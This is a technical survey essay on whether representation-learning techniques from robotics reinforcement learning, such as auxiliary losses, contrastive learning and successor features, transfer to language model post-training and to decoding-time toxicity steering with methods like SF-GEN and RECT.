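# Do representation-learning gains from robotics RL transfer to language model alignment?

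## Why control agents needed help with representations, and how language models are post-trained

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a system, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Engineers use RL to make simulated and real robots walk, reach and grasp, a field called control. Language model developers also use RL in the training that turns a network that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

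From the mid-2010s on, control researchers found that many agents learned faster when they were trained with an auxiliary loss as well as reward. An auxiliary loss is a second training objective, added here to improve the agent's representation, which is the vector of internal activations that encodes an input. The network computes rewards, values or actions from this vector. A language model trained with RL also encodes an input and computes actions from the encoding, so the same losses might help there, and several groups have tried them. Judging those attempts requires knowing something about what problems the losses solved in control and how developers train a language model.

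### What a control agent learns from

The basic terms are few, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard versions. At time $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less:

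$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy can act well just by picking the action with the highest value.

In deep RL a neural network does this work in two stages. An encoder $\phi$ turns the observation into a representation $z = \phi(s)$, and smaller networks on top of it compute the policy and the Q-function. A common way to train the Q-function is temporal-difference learning, which minimises

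$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The target on the left of the minus sign contains the network's own estimate for the next state (in practice an older copy of it), so the target moves while the network learns.

How hard this is depends heavily on the observation. An agent controlling a simulated walker can receive either a short list of joint positions and velocities or a camera image. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, a usual size in this research, contains 21,168 numbers, from which the encoder has to extract the joint positions. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) compared the two cases for one standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). After 500,000 steps on a walking task with a maximum score of about 1,000, SAC scored 948 from the simulator's state and 42 from pixels.

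That gap is the sample-efficiency problem in control. Agents need far more experience to reach the same skill from pixels than from the state. Gathering that experience takes computing time in a fast simulator, but months on hardware. Srinivas and colleagues point to a 2018 robot-grasping project that ran many robotic arms for several months to collect its data. Their argument for working on representations is hard to fault. If the state can be recovered from the pixels, an agent with the right encoder should learn about as fast from pixels as from the state.

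Reward alone is a poor signal for training that encoder. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained agents in 3D mazes where an apple is worth 1 point and the goal 10. Episodes in the randomly generated mazes lasted 60 to 300 seconds, or 900 to 4,500 decisions at their settings, and nearly every decision was followed by a reward of zero. Until the agent finds a reward, the temporal-difference loss only penalizes disagreement between neighbouring value estimates, so an encoder that maps every image to the same vector, with a value of zero, reduces it to zero. Even when rewards are frequent, each one provides only a single number for training an encoder that takes in thousands of pixels.

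### Auxiliary losses and what they bought

An auxiliary loss adds training targets taken directly from the agent's own experience. The total loss becomes $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the auxiliary term. The gradients of both terms pass through the same encoder.

Jaderberg and colleagues built an agent named UNREAL with three such terms. For pixel control, they divided the image into a 20 by 20 grid and trained a separate Q-function for each cell, using the amount of change in that cell's pixels as an artificial reward. This gave the encoder 400 signals at every step about how actions alter the scene. For reward prediction, the network saw three recent frames and had to classify the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples contained a reward, even when rewards were rare in play. The third term repeated the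 value-function training on stored experience. UNREAL never follows the policies that would make the most pixels change, which exist only to train the layers they share with the policy for the actual task.

On 13 maze and laser-tag levels, UNREAL raised the mean score from 54% of an expert human's to 87%, and the median from 45% to 92%. The paper says the mean more than doubled, but it rose by a factor of 1.6; only the median doubled. UNREAL reached the baseline's best score about ten times faster on average. On 57 Atari games, its mean was 880% of human performance and its median 250%, which shows how much a few games can raise the mean. The averages include only the best three training runs at each point, so they overstate both agents' performance, though presumably to a similar degree.

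In the same paper, the researchers also tried an auxiliary loss that made the network reconstruct its input image. Learning sped up at first, but the final scores were lower than with no auxiliary loss. They guessed that reconstruction uses the encoder's capacity on walls and textures, while the objects that give reward are small and seldom in view. An auxiliary loss can therefore do harm if it trains the encoder to keep information the task does not need.

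CURL, the method of Srinivas and colleagues, asks for something else: the encoder should recognise two views of the same moment. The method takes a short stack of frames and crops it at random twice. The encoding of one crop is the query $q$, the encoding of the other is the positive key $k_+$, and crops from other moments supply negative keys $k_i$. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is the error of a classifier that has to pick the positive out of the crowd:

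$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\exp(q^\top W k_+) + \sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)}$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, and a slowly moving average of the main encoder produces the keys. Nothing in the formula refers to reward or to time. Six control tasks have scores for all the main competitors, and the medians over those six tell most of the story:

| Agent | Input | Median score, 100,000 steps | Median score, 500,000 steps |
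|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | pixels | 188 | 188 |
| Dreamer, which learns a predictive model of its environment | pixels | 296 | 795 |
| CURL (SAC plus the contrastive loss) | pixels | 560 | 914 |
| SAC | simulator state | 779 | 923 |

After 100,000 steps, CURL scored 1.9 times as much as Dreamer but still well below the agent that reads the simulator's state. By 500,000 steps it nearly matched the state-based agent. The improvement on Atari was smaller. After 100,000 steps, CURL reached a median of 17.5% of human performance, compared with 16.1% for the same base algorithm without the contrastive loss.

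But CURL adds both a contrastive loss and training on randomly cropped images to plain SAC. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of these two changes in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* They gave a baseline the same data and image augmentation but no auxiliary loss, and compared it with nearly twenty self-supervised losses, including CURL's, image reconstruction, and prediction of the next state's representation from the current state and action. No loss meaningfully improved performance across the board. An automated search for the best weighted mixture of several losses did not clearly beat well-chosen augmentation either. The best method varied between environments, which included a real robot. So cropping was probably responsible for a good part of the improvement attributed to contrastive learning in 2020.

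This did not finish auxiliary losses in control. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, revisited the matter with one agent learning many tasks at once. Their agent, MR.Q, encodes the state and a description of the task, and trains small models to predict the next representation, the reward and whether the episode ends:

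$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MR.Q}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TD}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{predictive}}$$

The competing method was Newt, which learns similar predictions but also uses them to plan, by simulating possible futures and choosing the action that leads to the best one. MR.Q doesn't plan, so if it performs about as well as Newt, the benefit of the predictions comes from the encoder they train.

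MR.Q kept up with Newt on a benchmark of 200 tasks, from robot arms to Atari games. After 2 million steps, MR.Q had a normalised score of 0.11 against Newt's 0.08, though the two finished at about the same level. On 28 tasks that neither agent had seen, MR.Q started at 0.13 and Newt at 0.09. After 200,000 steps of further training, they had reached 0.62 and 0.55, and MR.Q had the better score on 17 of the 28 tasks. MR.Q was also ahead in five domains where both agents received image features from a frozen, pretrained vision network. This last result may be relevant to language models, whose features also come from pretraining.

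The comparison with Newt does not isolate the effect of the predictive loss, though. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed the encoder and fed raw states to the rest of the agent, the stripped version lost to MR.Q in three of four domains and tied in the fourth. It still matched or beat Newt in all four, so some of MR.Q's lead over Newt must come from the underlying algorithm. The ablation removed the encoder and the loss together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In a smaller but more informative experiment, they trained PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, with and without predictive representations at four network sizes on two simulated bodies. PPO did better with the representations at every size, and without them it gained little or nothing from larger networks. The paper leaves open whether these results extend beyond continuous control to tasks with long horizons.

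### Text generation as a decision process

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three kinds: fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches the format of instructions and replies; fine-tuning on human preferences; and RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. The second and third kinds use RL.

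To apply RL, one has to say what the states and actions are. In the token-level decision process, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out formally, the state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the token to the text:

$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t})$$

The language model is the policy. If the prompt asks for seven times eight, the first state is the question. The model emits "56", so the second state is the question followed by "56". The model then emits a special end-of-sequence token, which ends the episode. The transitions involve no chance or physics, because the next state is always the old text with the model's chosen token added at the end.

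Reward in this process is usually as sparse as possible. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets it to zero for every token except the end-of-sequence token, which receives the score $R(x,y)$ of the whole response, and uses no discount. The value $V^\pi(s_t)$ is then the expected score if the model continues from the text so far, and the Q-value of any token before the end is the value of the text with that token added.

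Some work treats the entire response as a single action instead of treating each token as one. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on RL with rule-based rewards, describes both views. In the response-level view, a one-turn conversation has no transitions, so there are no future states for a loss to predict. Most of the ideas that come from control therefore need the token-level view.

The response-level view has nonetheless left a mark on everyday practice. Scoring each token separately would require a learned value function over unfinished texts, and Han and Hu note that such a function is often difficult to get. Many systems avoid it by critic-free training: sample $G$ responses to the same prompt, score each, and push the policy towards those above the group's average. When the samples come from the current policy, the gradient estimate is

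$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \big(R(x,y_i) - \bar{R}\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average score. Every token in a response gets the same credit or blame. In MR.Q and CURL the auxiliary loss trained an encoder beneath a Q-function; a critic-free system has no such network, and a borrowed loss has to attach to the policy or to the model that supplies the scores.

### Where the reward comes from

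Nobody can write a reward formula for qualities such as how sincere an apology sounds, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from comparisons. Lambert describes three steps: training a model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and using RL to optimise the first model against the reward model.

A reward model is usually a language model whose output is a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to scores by assuming that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

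$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over pairs of a winning response $y_w$ and a losing one $y_l$. Only differences matter: adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. The signal is also thin in a way that a control researcher would recognise, since each pair of responses, possibly hundreds of tokens long, yields one binary label.

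The RL step then raises the score while holding the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on examples. In the compact form that appears in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), the aim is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

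The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement and was fitted to a limited set of responses. A policy that strays far enough from the reference model will produce responses that score well but that no annotator would have liked. At token level, the penalty splits into a term for each token, while the reward model's score still arrives only at the end of the response. Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction that developers fit the reward as if a response were one action, then optimise it token by token.

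The objective has an exact solution, which explains a good deal about the field. The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss makes $Z(x)$ cancel, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues carried the derivation over to the token-level process and showed that a language model's logits, its raw scores for the next token, are always the optimal Q-function for some reward under an objective of this kind. A control agent starts with an untrained Q-function. A language model starts with one that already encodes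 a policy for writing sensible text, although the reward to which it corresponds may be a strange one.

RL on checkable answers keeps the same states, actions and transitions but replaces the learned reward model $r_\theta$ with a program. The program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns, say, 1 or 0. Removing the learned reward model leaves only one of the two places where an auxiliary loss could go.

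### Four tests of transfer

Researchers have already tried using control losses in this pipeline. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), for instance, adds a contrastive loss from goal-reaching agents to a reward model. Whether the gain seen in control transfers with the loss depends on four questions.

One test of transfer is whether the control equation stays the same, because methods often keep their name when they move to a new field but lose the part that made them work. *Unsupervised RL Pretraining*, a survey by Chandra (2026), includes the example of successor features, which are an expected sum of future feature vectors. That sum lets an agent work out the value of a new reward without learning from scratch. A language version without the sum might still be useful, but its success would not be evidence about successor features.

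The history of CURL is the reason to check whether a new method beats the plain baseline on the same data. For a reward model, the fair baseline is a Bradley-Terry model that starts from the same pretrained network, trains on the same preference pairs, and has its settings tuned with equal care. If the new method also uses extra data or a new way of sampling it, the baseline has to use them too.

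In control, the auxiliary loss and the task share one agent, so the agent's task score directly measures whether the policy improved. RLHF trains the reward model separately from the policy, so a gain in the first may not carry over to the second. A reward model may rank a fixed set of responses more accurately and still train no better a policy, because the policy soon produces responses unlike those in the set. Higher ranking accuracy is a reason to run the RL experiment, but it can't replace it.

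Has anyone shown the gain on a language model of roughly the size that developers deploy, and on more than one kind of task? UNREAL's image encoder had two convolutional layers and learned entirely from the agent's own play. A large language model starts post-training with features learned from an enormous amount of text, and those may already include what an auxiliary loss would have taught a small network. The 2026 PPO experiment suggests the opposite, because the larger networks were the ones that could do little without the predictive loss, but those networks were also trained from scratch.

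## Successor features for steering text toward several goals

A Q-function combines knowledge of what is likely to happen after an action with knowledge of how much each outcome is worth. When the reward changes, an agent has to relearn the whole function, even though its knowledge of what happens next is still correct. Successor features store the two kinds of knowledge separately. That would suit language models well, since developers usually want a text to meet several goals at once, such as containing no threats and no insults, and they may want to add goals after training.

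### From successor representations to successor features

The idea began as a claim about representations. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that an agent should treat two states as similar to the extent that the states following them are similar. Two spots on either side of a long wall are close together on a map, but an agent setting out from them will pass through different places for some time, so a good representation puts them far apart. The successor representation describes a state $s$ by how often the agent will arrive at each state $\tilde{s}$ in future, with later arrivals discounted:

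$$M^\pi(s,\tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[s_{t+1} = \tilde{s}] \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The value of state $s$ is then $V^\pi(s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M^\pi(s,\tilde{s})\, r(\tilde{s})$. $M$ depends on the environment and the policy, and the task affects the value only through $r$.

A table like this needs an entry for every pair of states, which rules it out for camera images and for text, where almost every state is new. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore counted features instead of states. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of $d$ features:

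$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

If the agent's job is to collect objects, the features could record which kind of object it has just picked up, and $w$ what each kind is worth. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation that defines the Q-function:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i \phi_{t+i+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

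The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the successor features. It satisfies the same recursion as a Q-function, with $\phi$ in place of the reward, so the usual methods for learning Q-functions also work for it. When the task changes, the agent keeps $\psi$ and only has to find the new $w$ by regressing the observed rewards on the features, which is much easier than learning a Q-function from scratch.

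A reward can always be written as a linear function of the features, because the reward itself can be made a feature. It is harder to find features that will also work for rewards nobody has thought of yet.

There is another catch. Successor features belong to a particular policy, so $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$ with a new $w$ gives the value of carrying on with the old behaviour under the new reward, and the old behaviour may be poor. Barreto and colleagues dealt with this through generalised policy improvement. Suppose the agent has already learned policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ for earlier tasks and has the successor features of each. In every state it takes the action that looks best under any of them:

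$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w_{\mathrm{new}}$$

They proved that the combined policy is at least as good as each of the $n$ policies in every state. If the estimated values are off by up to $\epsilon$, the combined policy can fall short by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. It can also beat all of them when different policies are best in different states. Another theorem bounds the gap between the combined policy and the best one for the new task. The bound shrinks as the new $w$ gets closer to the weights of some task the agent has already solved.

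Successor features worked in two control experiments. In one, an agent moved through four rooms collecting three classes of object, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies without them, which itself earned roughly twice the return of plain Q-learning. Agents that learned the features from data on the first 20 tasks reached good performance faster than an agent given features that fit the reward exactly. In the other experiment, a simulated two-joint arm practised reaching for four of twelve targets and also got better at reaching the other eight. That result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the features were the negated distances to all twelve targets, so the researchers had built the unseen tasks into $\phi$.

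The four-room experiment is the better model for a language version, which should also show that features learned on some rewards can be used for different ones. Control researchers still use the method, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a deep version that learns $\phi$ by predicting the reward and reconstructing the state.

### A reward that arrives only at the end

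Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023) introduced SF-GEN in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*. They call it the first application of successor features to text generation. SF-GEN runs alongside the language model and adjusts next-token probabilities during generation, without changing the model's weights.

The rule for changing them comes from RECT, short for rectification, an earlier method by the same four researchers. RECT gives a reward of −1 when a finished text is undesirable, for instance toxic, and 0 in every other case, with no discount. $Q(s,a)$ is then minus the probability that the text ends up toxic if the model chooses token $a$ and goes on writing as usual. RECT limits the probability of the token accordingly:

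$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q(s,a)$$

Suppose 70% of the continuations after a certain token turn toxic. RECT then caps that token's probability at 0.3, which lowers a probability of 0.8 to 0.3 but has no effect on a probability of 0.1. Because $Q$ accounts for the rest of the text, RECT can also lower the probability of a word that is harmless in itself but tends to lead to toxic text.

A Q-function of this kind covers one definition of "undesirable", so RECT needs seven trained networks to control seven kinds of harm, and another for each kind added later. Successor features look like the obvious remedy, because a developer could learn $\psi$ once and then keep a short weight vector for each harm.

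The direct translation fails, however, because the reward comes only with the last token, as it still does in *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on value estimation for language models. The product $\phi(s')^\top w$ would have to be zero for every unfinished text and jump to −1 when the end-of-sequence token completes a toxic one. Of the 100 regression targets in a 100-token text, 99 are zero if the text is toxic and all are zero if it is harmless, so a $w$ close to zero fits the data very well but is useless. The features make the problem worse because adding an end token hardly changes what a toxic text is about but completely changes the target. Cao and colleagues call learning $w$ this way futile.

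They got round the problem by splitting the Bellman equation, the recursion that defines $Q$, into two cases. With no discount and slightly tidier notation, their version is

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} \phi(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is a finished text} \\ \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \psi^\pi(s',a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The features now have to match the reward only on finished texts, so the regression that finds $w$ can ignore unfinished ones. One step of the derivation treats two vectors as equal because their products with $w$ are equal, assuming that $w$ has no zero components. That assumption isn't enough, since different vectors can have the same product with a single $w$. The step is valid if the products have to be equal for every $w$, which the method needs anyway.

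Following the recursion to the end of the text gives

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(s_T) \mid s, a\big]$$

where $s_T$ is the finished text. This is the expected feature vector of the ending. One can get the same formula from the control version by setting $\phi$ to zero for all unfinished texts, so the algebra did survive the move. But the sum over future steps has only one term left in it. In the four rooms, $\psi$ counted every object the agent would pick up along the way, while in SF-GEN it describes only the place where the text stops.

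With a fixed list of seven harms, $\psi^\top w_j$ is very close to a value function with seven outputs, each predicting the chance of one harm. The difference is the layer of shared features, which lets a developer add an eighth weight vector without retraining $\psi$. This helps only if the eighth harm is roughly a linear function of the features the network learned for the first seven.

### Combining several harms

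A model that should avoid both insults and threats needs one cap per token, so SF-GEN has to merge several values into one. Averaging the rewards is the natural choice because the average of linear rewards is also linear, and its weight vector is the mean of theirs. In an example with two tokens and two harms, each feature measures one harm and has a weight of −1. Token A leads to endings with average features (0.2, 0.5), and token B leads to endings with (0.6, 0.1).

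| Token | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Q by averaging | Resulting cap | Q by minimum | Resulting cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.65 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.65 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Averaging makes the two tokens look equally safe, but token B leads to the first harm 60% of the time. The rule for that harm alone would cap the token's probability at 0.4. Averaging raises the cap to 0.65 because the token's low risk of the second harm offsets its high risk of the first. Cao and colleagues therefore take the minimum of the separate Q-values, which keeps the cap at or below the limit for each harm.

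The guarantee covers each harm separately. If no text contains both harms, token A leads to one or the other in 70% of cases, but its cap is still 0.5.

SF-GEN takes a minimum over several rewards for one policy, the unsteered model's. It therefore does not use generalised policy improvement, the part of the original framework that let control agents combine old skills by taking a maximum over several policies for one reward. Barreto and colleagues' bounds would not carry over as they stand in any case, because they divide by $1-\gamma$, which is zero for undiscounted text.

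### Training the networks

SF-GEN uses two networks, one for $\phi$ and one for $\psi$, both built on GPT-2 small. In the main experiments, they steer GPT-2 large. SF-GEN trains the $\phi$ network and the weight vectors together to predict the labels of finished texts.

The size of the vocabulary creates a problem that doesn't arise with a robot arm. The $\psi$ network has to output a feature vector for each of GPT-2's 50,257 possible next tokens. With 64 features and a hidden layer of 768 units, the last layer needs 768 × 50,257 × 64 parameters, or about 2.5 billion, roughly twenty times as many as the entire network beneath it. Cao and colleagues split this layer into two smaller matrices joined by a narrow inner layer of width $E$, which reduces the count to $768E + 50{,}257 \times 64 \times E$. If $E$ were 16, for example, the count would be about 51 million.

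They also compared two ways of learning $\psi$. Monte Carlo learning uses finished texts from the model and trains $\psi$ at every earlier token to predict the features of the actual ending. Bootstrapped learning is the temporal-difference method, which uses the network's own estimate at the next token as the target. Monte Carlo targets are unbiased but noisy, while bootstrapped targets are steadier but include the network's errors. Cao and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two methods. They had expected Monte Carlo to do better because transitions in text are deterministic, so the environment adds no noise, but this overlooks the model's own sampling, which is random and can take the same opening to very different endings. Dayan had presented temporal-difference learning as a good way to find the successor representation, but for text, ordinary regression from an unfinished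 passage to the features of its ending worked just as well.

### What SF-GEN gained

The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, each with 25 continuations by GPT-2 large. Cao and colleagues set aside 10,000 already toxic openings and trained on the rest. Their labels came from Perspective API, an automatic classifier that scores a text from 0 to 1 on toxicity and six related attributes. Their measure takes the worst score among 25 continuations of each test opening and averages these scores. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

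| Method | Maximum toxicity | Maximum threat score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 0.66 | 0.30 | 25.7 |
| DExperts, which contrasts a model of toxic text with one of non-toxic text | 0.38 | 0.18 | 42.3 |
| SF-GEN | 0.35 | 0.07 | 48.2 |
| RECT | 0.30 | 0.05 | 52.8 |

SF-GEN cut toxicity by nearly half but made the text somewhat less fluent. But RECT is the right baseline for judging successor features, because it applies the same cap without them, and it had lower scores than SF-GEN on six of the seven attributes. The exception was severe toxicity, where SF-GEN had 0.04 and RECT 0.06. In a second experiment, on openings that GPT-2 always continued in a negative tone, SF-GEN made 47% of continuations positive and RECT 52%. Cao and colleagues expected a small deficit like this, since SF-GEN has to express every reward as a linear function of shared features.

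The benefit of successor features was efficiency. RECT needed a separately trained model for each of the seven attributes, whereas SF-GEN needed one successor-feature network and seven short vectors. SF-GEN was slightly slower than RECT with a single attribute but overtook it as the number of attributes grew.

Combining attributes mostly worked. On 500 openings that tended to produce identity attacks, threats and sexual content, the unsteered scores were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.68. With all three weight vectors active, they fell to 0.24, 0.13 and 0.34, about as low as each vector achieved alone. Combining only the threat and sexual content vectors worked less well, giving scores of 0.25 and 0.45, against 0.18 and 0.33 for each vector alone. The paper doesn't explain this result, which is odd because adding an attribute under the minimum rule can only tighten the caps.

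SF-GEN also reduced toxicity in a larger, instruction-tuned model, GPT4All-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The model's maximum toxicity was 0.69. Prompting it to avoid toxic content lowered this to 0.56, and SF-GEN lowered it to 0.34. The researchers chose GPT4All-J because it shares GPT-2's vocabulary. If that means they reused networks trained on GPT-2's continuations, then $\psi$ was predicting how GPT-2 would finish each text, and those predictions were still accurate enough to help steer a different model.

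The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, though, because Perspective API supplied both the training labels and the test scores. SF-GEN had learned what this particular classifier flags, and a plain instruction had no such advantage. The sentiment experiment has the same overlap. RECT and SF-GEN share this advantage, so it matters less when comparing them with each other.

A larger gap is that SF-GEN's toxicity tests used only attributes from the seven whose labels were used to train $\phi$. The main advantage of successor features is that a new reward needs only a new $w$, and Barreto and colleagues tested this in the four rooms by learning features on some tasks and then switching to others. A fair test of SF-GEN would have learned $\phi$ and $\psi$ from six attributes and then fitted only a weight vector for the seventh, such as threats. Without that test, the results show only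 that seven related values can share one network, which a value function with seven outputs could probably have done too.

### After SF-GEN

GPT-2 large was already an old model in 2023, and SF-GEN is now of historical interest. Work on steering during decoding continued with other methods. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, lists several that reweight tokens with a reward model. It notes that they save training compute but usually make generation slower, and that response quality still needs to improve.

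Most of these later methods dropped the cap in favour of a token-level version of the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with a Q-value in place of the response's score. Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, give it as

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the KL penalty. A cap can only hold back risky tokens, while this rule also promotes tokens with good prospects, and it accepts any reward. The difficulty is that nobody has the optimal Q-function $Q^*$, so each method needs some way to estimate it.

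*Collab* comes close to generalised policy improvement, the part of the control framework that SF-GEN left out. Its library of old policies is a set of language models that other developers have already aligned to different goals. At each token, it estimates the long-term value of letting each model choose, and follows the model with the highest value for the target reward. Chakraborty and colleagues report up to 1.56 times the average reward of the best earlier decoding method. Because the target can be any reward function, they do not split the value into $\psi$ and $w$, and a new target means estimating new values.

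*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) uses text instead of a successor feature vector. Its "language successor model" is a language model that generates descriptions of possible futures, and the same model then generates an assessment of the action from several of them. This may well be useful, but without a feature vector there is no weight vector $w$ to swap when the reward changes. Work on personalisation such as *PAD* (2024) still uses weight vectors to represent individual users' preferences.

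Fine-tuning a model can reduce toxicity more than the decoding-time method DExperts does. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compares them for GPT-2 large on RealToxicityPrompts. Its prompts differ from those used to test SF-GEN and its scores are lower throughout, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The unsteered model had an average maximum toxicity of 0.385. DExperts reduced this to 0.314, while fine-tuning reduced it to 0.218 with PPO and 0.180 with DPO. The fine-tuned models also had lower perplexity than the original, although DPO's text was less varied. The comparison does not include SF-GEN, but SF-GEN had beaten DExperts by only 0.03 in 2023, and the fine-tuned models beat it by much more. The case for SF-GEN's approach on quality is therefore weak for developers who can change a model's weights. It may still appeal to those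 who cannot, or who want to switch goals on and off while the model runs.

### Successor representations of words

SF-GEN used successor features to compute values and did not change the language model's own representation. In *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2026) tested Dayan's original claim, that things with similar successors should have similar representations, on words. They trained a network on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles totalling 103 million tokens. The network sees one word at a time, from a vocabulary of 20,000, and predicts the discounted distribution of the words that follow, for discount factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

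The researchers then clustered the predictions for the 200 most frequent nouns, 200 most frequent verbs and 200 most frequent adjectives into three groups. The groups matched the word classes well, with verbs making up 91% of one group, adjectives 89% of another and nouns 85% of the third. Finer clustering on a larger vocabulary separated the numbers up to 31 from larger ones, apparently because the smaller numbers appear in dates next to the names of months.

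Immertreu and colleagues aren't quite right that this happened without any linguistic labels, because the training data included some information about word classes. They replaced every word outside the vocabulary with a tag for its word class, such as "unknown noun", and the network learned to predict those tags along with ordinary words.

It is also unclear how much predicting beyond the next word contributed. The match with word classes was best at a discount factor of 0.2 and worsened at 0.5 and again at 0.8. At 0.2, the next word carries 80% of the weight and the one after it 16%, which is nearly ordinary next-word prediction. The study did not test a network that predicts only the next word. A smaller, earlier paper, *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022), examined both kinds of prediction for about 40 words and found that next-word probabilities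 already sorted them by class. Immertreu and colleagues suggest that looking further ahead may need more context than a single word provides.

The study is evidence that a successor objective can organise a representation of language. It doesn't yet bear on alignment, because it involves no reward, no policy to improve and no generated text. Dayan computes values by multiplying $M$ by a vector of rewards, but Immertreu and colleagues learn only $M$. Their network also gives a word the same prediction wherever it occurs, so "may" has a single vector for the verb and the month. Reward models score whole responses to prompts, which would require an $M$ that depends on all the text so far.

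## Linear reward features and mixed policies for individual users

SF-GEN used each weight vector to describe a kind of harm, but a weight vector can also describe one person's preferences. RLHF normally pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model, which works badly when people disagree. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a policy trained on the pooled reward will tend to give everyone the first. Training a separate reward model and policy for each user would solve this, but few users would supply enough comparisons, and the training would take an enormous amount of computing.

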